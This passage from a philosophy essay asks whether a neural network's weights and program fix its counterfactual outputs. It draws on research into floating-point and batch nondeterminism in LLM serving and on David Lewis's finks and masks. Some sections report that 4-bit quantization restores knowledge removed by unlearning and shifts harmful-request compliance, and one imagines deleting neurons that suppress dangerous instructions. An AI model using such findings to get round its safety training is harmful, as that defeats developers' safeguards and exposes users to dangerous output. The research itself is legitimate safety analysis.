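This creates a risk of circularity. If two machines run the same program only when they would respond alike to other inputs, then it is trivial that machines with the same program would respond alike. To avoid this, we must identify the program by something present before the inputs arrive, such as the stored instructions and the circuits that carry them out. An engineer can compare these in two computers without running either. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a talk that answers Bishop, argues for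 the link this requires, which is that computational states that differ in their counterfactual properties must also differ in some of their actual properties. Maudlin's metal, the missing pins and Bishop's deleted paths all fit this claim. Premise 2 raises the question of whether it holds without exception for dispositions in general.

### Different internals with the same behaviour

Two networks can also differ inside and still agree on every input. The simplest way to bring this about is to swap the two neurons, together with their multipliers. The new network is

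- h1 = ReLU(x − 10)
- h2 = ReLU(x)
- y = h2 − w·h1

The reordered network gives the same output as the original for every x. The multiplier w has to move with the −10, because moving only the −10 produces a different function. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and any of them can produce the same function. A program that compared the two weight files number by number would report a mismatch, though one could say that reordering hardly counts as a difference, because each neuron keeps the same connections and only its position on the list changes.

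*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to change a transformer's weights without changing its output. An attention head, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions in a text, contains two tables of numbers that affect the output only through their product. Doubling every number in one table and halving every number in the other changes every non-zero weight in both but leaves the product the same, much as 2 × 6 and 4 × 3 are both 12.

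Some weights have no effect on a network's output. Suppose the two-neuron network gains a third neuron, h3 = ReLU(−h1 − 1), and its output becomes y = h1 − w·h2 + v·h3. Since h1 is never negative, −h1 − 1 is at most −1, so h3 is always 0 and v can be any number without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that many parameters in real networks play no part in the computation, which makes the networks harder to understand from their weights. They suggest that if N_free of a network's N parameters can vary freely in this way, the network effectively has only N − N_free parameters.

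A weight that is idle on the available data may still affect the output on other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues measure how far two sets of weights differ in behaviour by averaging the squared difference between their outputs over the training data. For the inputs 2, 5 and 8, this measure is 0 for w = 0 and w = 6, so w looks as idle as v. Adding the input 12 raises the measure to 12²/4 = 36.

The same thing can happen when activations depend on each other, which is one of three sources of free parameters that Bushnaq and colleagues identify. If all the data are 10 or above, h1 is always 10 more than h2, so adding c·(h1 − h2 − 10) to the output, for any number c, changes nothing on those data. When x = 5, however, this adds c·(5 − 0 − 10) = −5c. Weights that are free on a data set may therefore still affect counterfactual behaviour, and only weights like v, which make no difference on any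 input, are irrelevant to it.

Two machines can also produce the same outputs by entirely different methods. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that does a long calculation to test whether its input number is prime, then outputs 0 in either case. The second machine also outputs 0 at every step of the calculation, so no input makes their outputs differ.

This pair creates a difficulty for Chalmers's own account of what it is to run a program. Suppose the first machine also has a dial and keeps a full record of its inputs. We can label each possible record with the state the prime tester would be in after those inputs. Under these labels, the first machine passes from state to state as the prime tester would, for all inputs, although it never tests a number. Chalmers responds by requiring a state to consist of several components in separate regions of the machine, each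 changing as the program specifies, given the others. Neural networks fit this requirement, since their activations are separate numbers and the program defines how each one depends on the rest.

The most extreme case is a machine that only looks things up. Chalmers mentions a "giant lookup table" that Ned Block discussed in 1981, which lists an output for every series of inputs. For the two-neuron network with w = 6, a table for the whole numbers from 0 to 20 would need 21 entries, including 5 for input 11, 0 for input 12 and −5 for input 13. The table gives the same outputs as the network on these inputs without multiplying or subtracting.

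A table for conversation would be far larger. If a person could choose among only 1,000 messages at each turn, the tenth reply would need 1,000¹⁰ entries, or a 1 followed by 30 zeros. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that such a program must be exhaustive and not rest on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. This matters here too, because a table with gaps would match a network only on the inputs that somebody had entered. Chalmers points out that any table in our world would be finite, so it would stop matching the network once a conversation went on longer than the table covered.

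Networks that compute the same function may still respond differently when researchers overwrite their activations. The rescaled network y = ReLU(x) − (w/2)·ReLU(2x − 20) gives the same output as the original for every input. If w = 6 and the input is 5, the second neuron's activation is 0 in both networks. Replacing that 0 with a 3 makes the original output 5 − 6·3 = −13 and the rescaled network output 5 − 3·3 = −4. The lookup table has no second neuron, so the same change can't be made to it.

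## Why identical weights can give different outputs on real machines

A network's weights, program and input determine its output if the arithmetic is exact. Real computers round most results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Two machines can therefore apply the same formulas to the same weights and input and get different outputs, which makes premise 1 harder to satisfy than it looks.

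### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store the numbers in a network in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of leading digits and a record of where the point goes. One common format keeps about 16 decimal digits. In that format:

- (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1
- 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

On paper, both sums equal 1. In the first, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1. In the second, the computer first has to store −10²⁰ + 1, which is −99,999,999,999,999,999,999. That number has 20 digits, so the computer rounds it to −10²⁰ and the 1 disappears.

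Language models add up thousands of products to get a single activation, often using numbers stored with few digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result. It uses bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit format that can store only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078) between 1 and 2. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves 1. A 32-bit format gives the same answer for both orders in this example.

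Rounding alone does not make a calculation unpredictable. Two machines that add the same numbers in the same order and round by the same rule get the same result, so the proof for exact arithmetic still works if we replace addition with rounded addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models) repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times and produced identical digits every time. But adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounded result, and the usual formulas for a network don't specify an order because it makes no difference in exact arithmetic.

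### From a rounding difference to a different text

With random sampling switched off, a language model's software always picks the next token (a word or part of a word) with the highest score. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits of each number, and the score for "know" is 100 plus five contributions of 0.4 each, while "have" scores 101.

1. One machine adds the five small numbers first and gets 2. Adding 100 gives "know" a score of 102, so "know" wins.
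2. Another machine starts from 100 and adds the small numbers one at a time. Each time it gets 100.4 and rounds back to 100. "Know" ends with 100, so "have" wins.
3. The chosen word becomes part of the input for the next one, so the two machines are now working on different texts, and even exact arithmetic could give different scores from here on.

Yuan and colleagues found a case in which rounding differences changed the model's most likely next word. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the top two words is usually too large for rounding to matter, but a long answer has many chances for a near tie, and a single changed word can change the rest of the text.

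### Other people's requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with random sampling off. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

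Thinking Machines Lab attributes the differences to batch size. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each GPU core can work through a whole sum from start to finish. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. The order of addition in one user's sum can therefore change with the number of other people using the server. Yuan and colleagues give a more popular explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order and the chip adds the results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because the software for running language models normally avoids adding numbers in order of arrival.

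The remedy is to do the arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 answers about Feynman identical, but it is slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how load affects longer reasoning. They gave two models the 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of math word problems, on an ordinary server with sampling off. They ran the problems 8 at a time, then 64, then all at once.

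| Model | Problems whose text changed | Problems whose final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 | 33 | 93.71%, 93.93%, 94.01% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 | 16 | 94.69%, 94.92%, 94.62% |

For Qwen, load changed the wording on about 60% of the problems and the answer on 2.5%, while accuracy moved by 0.3 percentage points. Some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

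Xin and colleagues also found that fixing the order within each calculation is not enough if the software still uses the batch to choose between routines for the same calculation. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, whereas the deterministic modes built into two popular servers take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

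Load can affect whether a model refuses a request, though apparently not often. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that changing the batch altered the label on 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of capability tests. These figures are probably too high, because when reviewers read 63 of the replies that seemed to have changed, they found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as cases where the model had refused both times in different words.

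### Different chips and number formats

Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. With bfloat16 and no random sampling, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings. That test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point, but the text of over 90% of the answers diverged somewhere across the 12 settings.

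With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% diverged. Because 32-bit numbers take about twice the memory and time, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. With LayerCast, divergence stayed below 3.4%. More digits make a flip less likely but don't rule it out. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that three types of GPU still compute different scores under LayerCast, though they usually choose the same tokens because the differences are too small to change which token scores highest. It also provides replacement software for the layers that do most of the multiplying, and in its tests this software gave identical digits on all three types of GPU.

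A model can give different outputs on different GPUs even when batch effects are controlled. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared one small model's outputs on two GPUs of the same generation, with the same server software and protection against batch effects. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls, but accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point, and none of the conclusions the study rechecked changed.

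The serving software can matter more than the chip. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares six serving programs on GSM8K. With Llama 3.1 8B, five scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and the sixth, Ollama, scored 73.3%. A gap that large may come from something other than rounding, such as differences in how the programs present the question to the model.

### Rounding the weights themselves

People who run models on phones and laptops often save memory by rounding the weights, which is called quantization. In a 4-bit copy, each weight can take only one of 16 values within its group. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their rounded copies. For two of the models, Kaya first generated 100 replies twice from the same unrounded weights and got the same text every time, so the software and hardware were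 unlikely to explain any differences between the originals and the copies.

After rounding to 8 bits, only 7% to 35% of replies matched the original token for token, depending on the model, but the models complied with nearly the same share of harmful requests. Rounding to 4 bits had a larger effect on one model, Llama-3.2-3B, whose compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% on 400 harmful requests that Kaya had set aside for the final test.

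Kaya then made random changes to the weights, as large as the rounding errors, to test whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same. These changes moved compliance up or down by a few points, with an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the actual errors reversed the estimated effect, and halving them produced a drop of 5.8 points, so the particular pattern of errors was responsible. Another 4-bit format did not noticeably change the model's compliance, so a developer can't infer from the number of bits how a copy will behave.

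Average accuracy can hide such changes. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that rounded models stayed within 2% of the original accuracy while up to 13.6% of their answers switched between right and wrong. The switches were most common when the model's two best options were close.

A rounded copy has different weights from the original, so this doesn't count against the argument for yes, but it does limit what a developer can infer from testing the original. Rounding can also make two different networks more alike. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied models that had been further trained to forget certain texts. Models trained with methods designed to protect their general abilities retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues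 explain that the extra training changes the weights very little. If it moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.55, for instance, and both values round to 0.5, rounding undoes the change. Developers have since looked for training methods that avoid this, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports one that leaves models recovering less of the forgotten knowledge at 4 bits.

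### Whether the batch and the machine count as part of the network

The batch experiments are harder to reconcile with the argument. Two identical servers can run the same weights and software, with sampling off and nothing stored from earlier requests, and still answer the same question differently because one is busy and the other is idle. If only the question counts as input, then two networks with the same internal state have responded differently to the same input because of something outside both of them.

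Xin and colleagues write the output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s is the random seed, M is the model's code and weights, and D is the deployment, including the serving software and the GPUs. T is the list of settings that Detent fixes, and B is the state of the batch. A server is batch-invariant if changing B alone never changes y. The formula makes it easy to see what a defender of the argument can do, which is to move B to the input or D to the network.

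If B belongs to the input, the busy server and the idle one received different inputs, so they are not a counterexample. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that a server is deterministic in this sense, since the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. Other people's questions can count as part of the input even though users don't see them, as a random draw can. This may still seem odd, because the content of those questions usually makes no difference and only the way the software groups the work does. The drawback is that "What would the model do with this question?" then has a separate answer for each possible batch, and someone checking whether a question could ever bring out a dangerous reply would have to consider them all.

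If D counts as part of the network, copies on different GPUs differ internally, so their different outputs don't threaten the argument. Including D is natural because the program already includes the arithmetic used. The conclusion still holds for networks that match in chips and software as well as weights. But the weights file alone no longer determines what the model would write, and a developer who tests a model on one kind of GPU cannot assume that customers with another kind will get the same text.

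Counting the machine as part of the network does not resolve the case of the two identical servers, though. Requests already waiting in a server's memory could count as stored data, but others may arrive from outside the machine after the question and join the batch while the model is still writing its answer.

We have some freedom in deciding what counts as part of the system and what counts as its input. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis imagines a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he and it came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect Lewis, that Lewis is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the pair is disposed to respond when its parts meet. Lewis thinks the choice makes no difference in simple cases. For a server, it seems most sensible to count the chips and software as part of the system, because they are there before the question arrives, and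 to count the other requests as part of the input. The thesis then holds as long as the hardware works properly. Batch-invariant software makes it more useful, because the other requests no longer affect the answer, so each question again has one answer on a given deployment.

In most of these experiments, the weights alone nearly determined how often a model was right but left much of its wording open. That may be enough for someone choosing a model to do arithmetic. It is less reassuring for someone worried about one rare reply, since whether the model gives it could depend on a near tie.

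### Arithmetic and laws of nature

A network's output depends on its weights, its input and the arithmetic used to compute it. An example is the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 10), with w = 6 and x = 12.34. Exact arithmetic gives 12.34 − 6·2.34 = −1.7. A machine that keeps three significant digits rounds the input to 12.3 and gets 12.3 − 6·2.3 = −1.5. So "the same weights give the same outputs" needs the condition "under the same arithmetic". Arithmetic seems to play the same part here as the laws of nature do in Lewis's principle about duplicates, which needs the condition "under the same laws of nature".

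The comparison between laws of nature and machine arithmetic fails because arithmetic can vary within a single world. Loewer's *Laws and Natural Properties* (2007) explains that Lewis took laws to be regularities that follow from the best systematic account of all the facts about perfectly natural properties and relations. On that view, the laws depend on the whole world and everything in it shares them, so Lewis's condition that the laws be the same matters only when we compare things in different possible worlds. But arithmetic can differ between two chips on the same desk, and the order of addition can change on a single chip from one request to the next.

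Unlike the laws of nature, computer arithmetic also varies between machines, because engineers choose how many digits to keep and build that choice into circuits and software. If two machines under the same laws round the same numbers differently, they must differ physically somewhere, unless chance in the physics explains the difference. Machines that differ physically are not duplicates in Lewis's sense, so their different outputs are compatible with his principle.

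## Dispositions, and what happens when the surroundings interfere

Suppose two machines match in everything inside them that affects their output, including how they round numbers. By premise 2 they have the same dispositions, and premise 3 is supposed to link those dispositions to what each machine would do. On the simple conditional analysis this link is automatic, because being disposed to give a response to a stimulus means that one would give it if the stimulus occurred. Lewis argues in *Finkish Dispositions* that this analysis is false, using cases in which something interferes between stimulus and response. These cases also count against premise 3.

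### The electro-fink and the sorcerer

The philosopher C. B. Martin devised the first such case, which he published in 1994. A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined connecting a dead wire to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects any contact and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. While nothing touches the wire, it is dead, but it is live according to the simple analysis because it would conduct if a conductor touched it.

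The machine can also run on a reverse cycle, in which it makes a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. Before contact the wire is live, although it would not conduct if touched. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested.

In Lewis's example, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass, which is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from the same production line. He watches the glass but does nothing to it. If anything strikes it, he will cast a spell that toughens it before it can break.

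Lewis applies his principle about duplicates twice here. An unprotected glass from the same line is disposed to break when struck, so the glass the sorcerer protects is too. The unprotected glass is not disposed to lose its fragility when struck, so the protected glass isn't either. This second step answers the claim that the protected glass has a more complicated disposition, to become tough when struck. According to Lewis, a disposition of the sorcerer protects the glass.

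Lewis argues that the spell has time to work because a struck glass breaks only after tiny cracks build up, and the spell can stop that process halfway. This is his reply to the objection that if the glass stays fragile for a moment after the blow, it should break in that moment, and if it changes instantly, the change would require a strange kind of causation. An ordinary circuit breaker can interrupt a process in the same way. A live wire may be disposed to deliver enough current for long enough to kill someone, but a fast breaker would cut the current first.

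The principle applies only to duplicates subject to the same laws of nature, because what causes what depends on the laws. If the forces between molecules were much stronger, for example, an exact duplicate of a fragile glass might survive a blow. Lewis insists on this condition but notes that it is controversial, because some philosophers think the laws could not have been different.

The sorcerer's glass and its unprotected duplicate are equally fragile, but only the unprotected one would break if struck. So two things can share all their dispositions and still differ in their counterfactual behaviour. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that the protected glass would break if struck, so they cannot both be true as stated. Lewis thinks the principle about duplicates is clearly more compelling than the simple analysis. Anyone who agrees with him has to revise premise 3.

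### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis's repair starts from the idea of a causal basis. When a glass breaks under a blow, the blow and some property of the glass, presumably its molecular structure, together cause it to break. That property is the causal basis of the glass's fragility. Different fragile things can have different causal bases.

On the reformed analysis, a thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has a property B at t that meets these conditions:

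1. B is intrinsic to x.
2. We suppose that x undergoes s at t and keeps B until some later time t′.
3. In that case, s and x's having B would jointly be an "x-complete cause" of x's giving r.

The first condition preserves the principle about duplicates. If a basis could be extrinsic, two duplicates could have different bases and so different dispositions. Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother is neither. The brother will hurt anyone who bothers Willie. If having such a brother could be a causal basis, Willie himself would be disposed to bring harm to his attackers. Lewis thinks this is wrong, because the disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother. He accepts that the condition could have surprising results, such as that electrons would not be disposed to repel one another if negative charge turned out to depend on a surrounding medium.

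The second condition deals with finks. The sorcerer's glass would lose its structure if struck, but it is still fragile because it would break if it were struck and kept that structure until the cracks had spread. It is consistent to say that the glass would not keep its structure and that it would break if it did.

Lewis considers the simpler option of holding everything inside the glass fixed, but finds that this fixes too much. A glass whose interior did not change could not bend, vibrate or crack, so it could not break. Likewise, a network cannot process a new input unless its activations change. The weights and the program must stay the same from the arrival of the input until the output is ready.

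The third condition requires B to help cause the response. Without this condition, B could be the colour of the glass, which the glass might keep while breaking for other reasons. Lewis adds "x-complete" to rule out a subtler case. Suppose breaking takes both thin walls and brittle material, and a tough glass has only the thin walls, but a sorcerer would make it brittle the moment anything struck it. The thin walls would then be part of the cause of its breaking, but the glass is not fragile now. An x-complete cause includes every intrinsic property of x that contributes to the response, though it may leave out causes outside x, so the thin walls don't qualify without the brittleness.

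This analysis lets us restate premise 3 as the claim that a thing's dispositions settle what it would do on a given input if it kept the causal basis of those dispositions until it had responded. This claim is weaker than the original premise, and three versions of the two-neuron network show how much weaker.

### An operator, a filter and a network that changes itself

The network computes h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 10) and y = h1 − w·h2. Two copies have w = 6, so each would normally output 0 for the input 12. Nobody watches the first copy, but an operator watches the second and will set its w to 0 if an input above 10 arrives.

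Suppose the watched copy receives 12. It computes h1 = 12 and h2 = 2, the operator changes w from 6 to 0 before the last step, and the output is 12 − 0·2 = 12. The unwatched copy would output 0. Before any input arrives, the copies have the same weights, program and stored data, and on Lewis's view the same dispositions, but they would give different outputs for any input above 10. The operator is a fink. Lewis's reformed analysis still gives both copies the same disposition, because the watched copy would also output 0 if it kept w = 6 until the end.

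The operator might instead read each request and change w before passing it on. Lewis's discussion of finks that anticipate the stimulus suggests two ways of asking what the network would do. One is to suppose that 12 reaches the network at noon and that everything before noon happened as it actually did. The operator then had no request to read, so w is still 6 and the output is 0. The other is to suppose that a user sends 12, in which case the user gets 12 back. Someone studying the weights would want the first answer, which is about the network, while someone worried about users would want the second, which is about the whole service.

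Now suppose nobody changes the weights, but a filter withholds one copy's negative outputs from its user. Given 20, both copies compute 20 − 6·10 = −40, but only the other copy's user sees the result. The copies share their weights, activations and outputs, so their behaviour differs only if "behaviour" means what reaches the user. Turyn's *On dispositional masks* similarly distinguishes a glass, which is disposed to break when dropped, from the larger object made up of the glass and its bubble wrap, which is not. Likewise, the network is disposed to compute −40, but the network with its filter is not disposed to show it to anyone.

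The filter acts after the network has finished, whereas bubble wrap stops the process that leads from the drop to the breaking. Philosophers call this kind of interference a mask or an antidote. A closer match in a network would be a device that holds the second neuron at 0. The multiplier would stay at 6, but the output for 20 would be 20 − 6·0 = 20 instead of −40.

Masks are a harder problem for Lewis's analysis than finks are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, a glass in protective packing would keep its molecular structure throughout a blow and still not break, so the reformed analysis seems to imply that the glass is not fragile. The network with the held neuron raises the same difficulty, because it keeps its weights and program and still doesn't output −40. *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited* (Gundersen 2017) examines why the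 analysis has this weakness and whether Lewis's own paper contains the means to defend it.

Lewis responds by describing the stimulus more carefully. We might define a poison as something disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but we should add "without its antidote". He suspects that this and talk of masks are only two ways of describing the same cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a tension here. If the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but its unpacked duplicate is, then duplicates differ in their dispositions after all. Lewis could avoid this by giving both glasses only the more specific disposition to break when struck without packing. But then the unpacked glass would lack the simpler disposition that his argument about the sorcerer relied on.

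Turyn objects to this strategy in general. Too many things could prevent a glass from breaking for anyone to list them all. A catch-all condition such as "unless something interferes" risks being empty, because it may mean only that the glass would break unless it didn't.

Such a condition is easier to state for a network, because its program lists every step between input and output. We can require that the machine apply each step of the stored program to the stored weights and the correct earlier results. The device that holds the second neuron at 0 breaks this condition, as does the operator who changes w partway through. An engineer can check each step without already knowing what the final output should be, so the condition is not empty. Premise 3 then becomes the claim that a network's dispositions determine what it would output if the machine carried out the whole program correctly.

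In the last case, the change comes from inside. After computing h2, the program adds it to w and uses the new w in the last step, so the network in effect trains itself as it processes inputs. Starting from w = 6, the input 12 gives h2 = 2, so w becomes 8 and the output is 12 − 8·2 = −4. If the input is 12 again, w becomes 10 and the output is −8.

Two exact copies of this network have the same updating rule and starting weight, so they share all their dispositions and, if nobody interferes, all their counterfactual behaviour. Given 12 repeatedly, both would output −4, then −8, and so on. If only one receives a 12, they stop being duplicates, because its w becomes 8 while the other's stays at 6. Someone who copied the weight but overlooked the rule would wrongly predict an output of 0. Unlike the operator, the rule does not undermine the argument for yes, because it is part of the program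 and premise 1 requires the programs to match.

### Hájek on surroundings and chance

Some philosophers keep the simple analysis in the sorcerer's case and give up the principle about duplicates. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek accepts that the sorcerer's glass is fragile and that it would not break, but denies that it is disposed to break when struck. He says the glass is disposed to turn into a sturdy one because the sorcerer is there. Similarly, a match in a kitchen is disposed to light, while an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not.

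Hájek adds that Lewis cannot easily insist that dispositions are intrinsic. Lewis analyses them using statements about what would happen, and on his own theory the truth of such statements depends on comparisons between entire possible worlds. Lewis can reply that his analysis requires a disposition to have an intrinsic basis. But whether that basis would cause the response may still depend on the surroundings, as with the packed glass.

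Hájek suggests including the surroundings in the stimulus. The match and its duplicate in the vacuum would then both be disposed to light when struck in air. For the network, "the input 12 while an operator is watching" and "the input 12 with nobody watching" would be different stimuli. The copies could again share all their dispositions, since the unwatched copy would also output 12 if the operator were watching it. This affects the argument for yes in much the same way as Lewis's repair, since under both proposals copies give the same answers only if their surroundings treat them alike during the run.

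Hájek's main objection concerns more ordinary objects than enchanted glasses. Suppose a glass has a 90% chance of breaking when struck. It is fragile, but it is false that it would break if struck, because it might survive. Hájek calls dispositions like this minkish, after the word "might". The reformed analysis doesn't help, because it requires that the blow and some property of the glass would cause the glass to break, and they don't if it survives.

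A disposition can also be minkish when no chance is involved. A glass might be delicate everywhere except for one strong spot covering a tenth of its surface. Whether it would break depends on where the blow lands, which "if struck" does not specify. Adding "probably" to the analysis does not solve this, because a blow to the strong spot would almost certainly not break the glass.

Both problems arise for language models. A model that draws "yes" with probability 0.7 is disposed to say "yes", but it might say "no". Unless the random draw counts as part of the input or the internal state, premise 3 can establish only that copies have the same chance of giving each answer.

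The strong spot corresponds to the many ways of wording one request. People may say that a model is disposed to refuse requests for a dangerous recipe, even if it would give the recipe in response to a few wordings. That disposition does not settle how the model would respond to a particular wording, so Premise 3 has to be about exact inputs, down to the last character, rather than kinds of request.

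For general statements like "it refuses dangerous requests", an account by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman may fit better. On this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, something is disposed to give a response if it would do so in a suitable proportion of fully specified cases. Critics say proportions are hard to make sense of when there are infinitely many cases. At least for a deterministic program, a maximum input length removes this difficulty by making the number of possible inputs finite. It is still unclear how much weight to give each input. A wording that almost nobody would type might matter very little when summarising the model's usual behaviour but a great deal when assessing its dangers.

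### Can a fink be internal?

The self-updating network seems to contain its own fink. It has w = 6, and if it kept that weight it would output 0 for the input 12, but its own program changes the weight first. Philosophers disagree about whether an object with an internal fink has the disposition that the fink prevents it from showing.

Lewis allows an object to have conflicting dispositions. He says a glass could have one intrinsic property that would make it break when struck and another that would remove the first in time to prevent the break. The glass would then be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, though the disposition to break would be finkish. On this view, the network is finkishly disposed to output 0 for 12 and also disposed to output −4.

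Handfield and Bird disagree in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. Suppose the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, so that the glass itself would change its structure when struck. They find it plausible that this glass is not fragile. They also consider a pile of uranium big enough to melt down, with boron rods above it and a safety mechanism that drops the rods when radiation rises. The uranium on its own is disposed to melt down, but the whole system of uranium, rods and mechanism is not, as long as the mechanism works.

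In Handfield and Bird's example of a mask, Joon's body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, so he adds some to his drink. The added enzyme is an antidote, but he is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body makes its own lactase. If an antidote inside the body also left the disposition in place, Jim would be lactose intolerant too, which they regard as wrong.

Sungho Choi supports this position with two tests, which Handfield describes in *Unfinkable dispositions*. The first is whether the thing would give the response, and the second is whether some exact duplicate of it, under the same laws, clearly has the disposition. The sorcerer's glass passes the second test because its unprotected duplicate is clearly fragile. The enchanted glass fails both because every duplicate of it carries the enchantment. The self-updating network fails both tests for the disposition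 to output 0 because all its duplicates have the updating rule.

On the other side, Randolph Clarke describes a man with an internal condition that drains his strength whenever he touches something heavy, and says the man is strong until he touches it. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, reports Choi's reply that this reasoning attributes too many dispositions to things. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes other metals rust, and only the layer of oxide it forms protects it. By Clarke's reasoning, Choi argues, aluminium would be disposed to rust, and a healthy bird in flight would be disposed to fall out of the sky.

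Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, offers a way to separate good cases from bad ones. Tugby imagines a robot, Batfink, with enough charge to kill anyone who touches it. A device inside disconnects the battery on contact, so the robot is safe to touch. If someone removed the device, the robot would be deadly. Tugby argues that removing the device adds nothing that could create a new power to kill, so the robot must have been disposed to electrocute people all along.

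Tugby's test has two conditions. The object must have a part we would normally take to give it the disposition, and it must be possible to remove the fink without adding anything positive to the object. Batfink meets both. Aluminium fails the second, because the only way to stop it forming its oxide layer is to turn it into a different material. Tugby disagrees with Choi about the bird, which has to work constantly to stay in the air.

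Tugby's argument may be weakest in its claim that an absence can't help to give a thing a disposition. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis instead lets negative properties serve as causal bases because they make a difference to what happens. If Lewis is right, the robot could gain the disposition to electrocute people just by losing its device.

Kittle suggests that the two sides may be talking about different dispositions. "Disposed to fall" is incomplete until we specify the circumstances, and a bird surely is disposed to fall in a vacuum. Dispositions also vary in how reliably they produce their response. A boy in a youth football game may count as disposed to score if he scores on 30% of his runs, and also as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it on 20%. But if a bird flies in 90% of the relevant situations, it can fall in at most 10% of them, so it cannot also have a highly reliable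 disposition to fall in the same circumstances.

The debate was still open when *Reverse-Cycle Intrinsic Finks* (Choi 2019) discussed internal finks that work in reverse, giving a thing a disposition just as the stimulus arrives. The argument that a network's internals fix its counterfactual behaviour doesn't depend on how that debate is settled. An internal fink is part of the thing, so exact duplicates all have it. Every copy of the self-updating network would answer −4 when given 12, whether or not we also say that it is finkishly disposed to answer 0.

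The dispute does affect how we describe some networks. Suppose one group of neurons in a model would produce dangerous instructions, but another group always suppresses them. The model is disposed to give the instructions by Tugby's test, provided someone could remove the suppressing neurons without adding anything, but not by Choi's tests. We can ignore this disagreement if we only want to know what the intact model would write. But if a user might delete the suppressing neurons, we need to know what the remaining ones would do. The original weights and program determine that too, once we specify which neurons the user deletes.

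### Plus and quus

Internal finks became important in a debate about what makes it true that someone is following one rule rather than another. The problem comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Handfield and Bird present it through two people, Don and Van. Don means addition by "plus". Van means quus, a function that equals the ordinary sum when both numbers are less than 57 and is 5 otherwise. If neither has ever worked with a number as large as 57, all their past answers agree. Asked for 68 plus 57, Don should say 125 and Van should say 5.

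No finite list of past answers can show which rule someone follows, because many rules fit the list but differ on other cases. Tests of networks have the same limitation. The two-neuron networks with w = 0 and w = 6 give the same answers for inputs up to 10, as plus and quus do below 57.

An obvious suggestion is that Don and Van differ in their dispositions, since Don is disposed to answer 125 and Van to answer 5. Kripke rejects it for three reasons:

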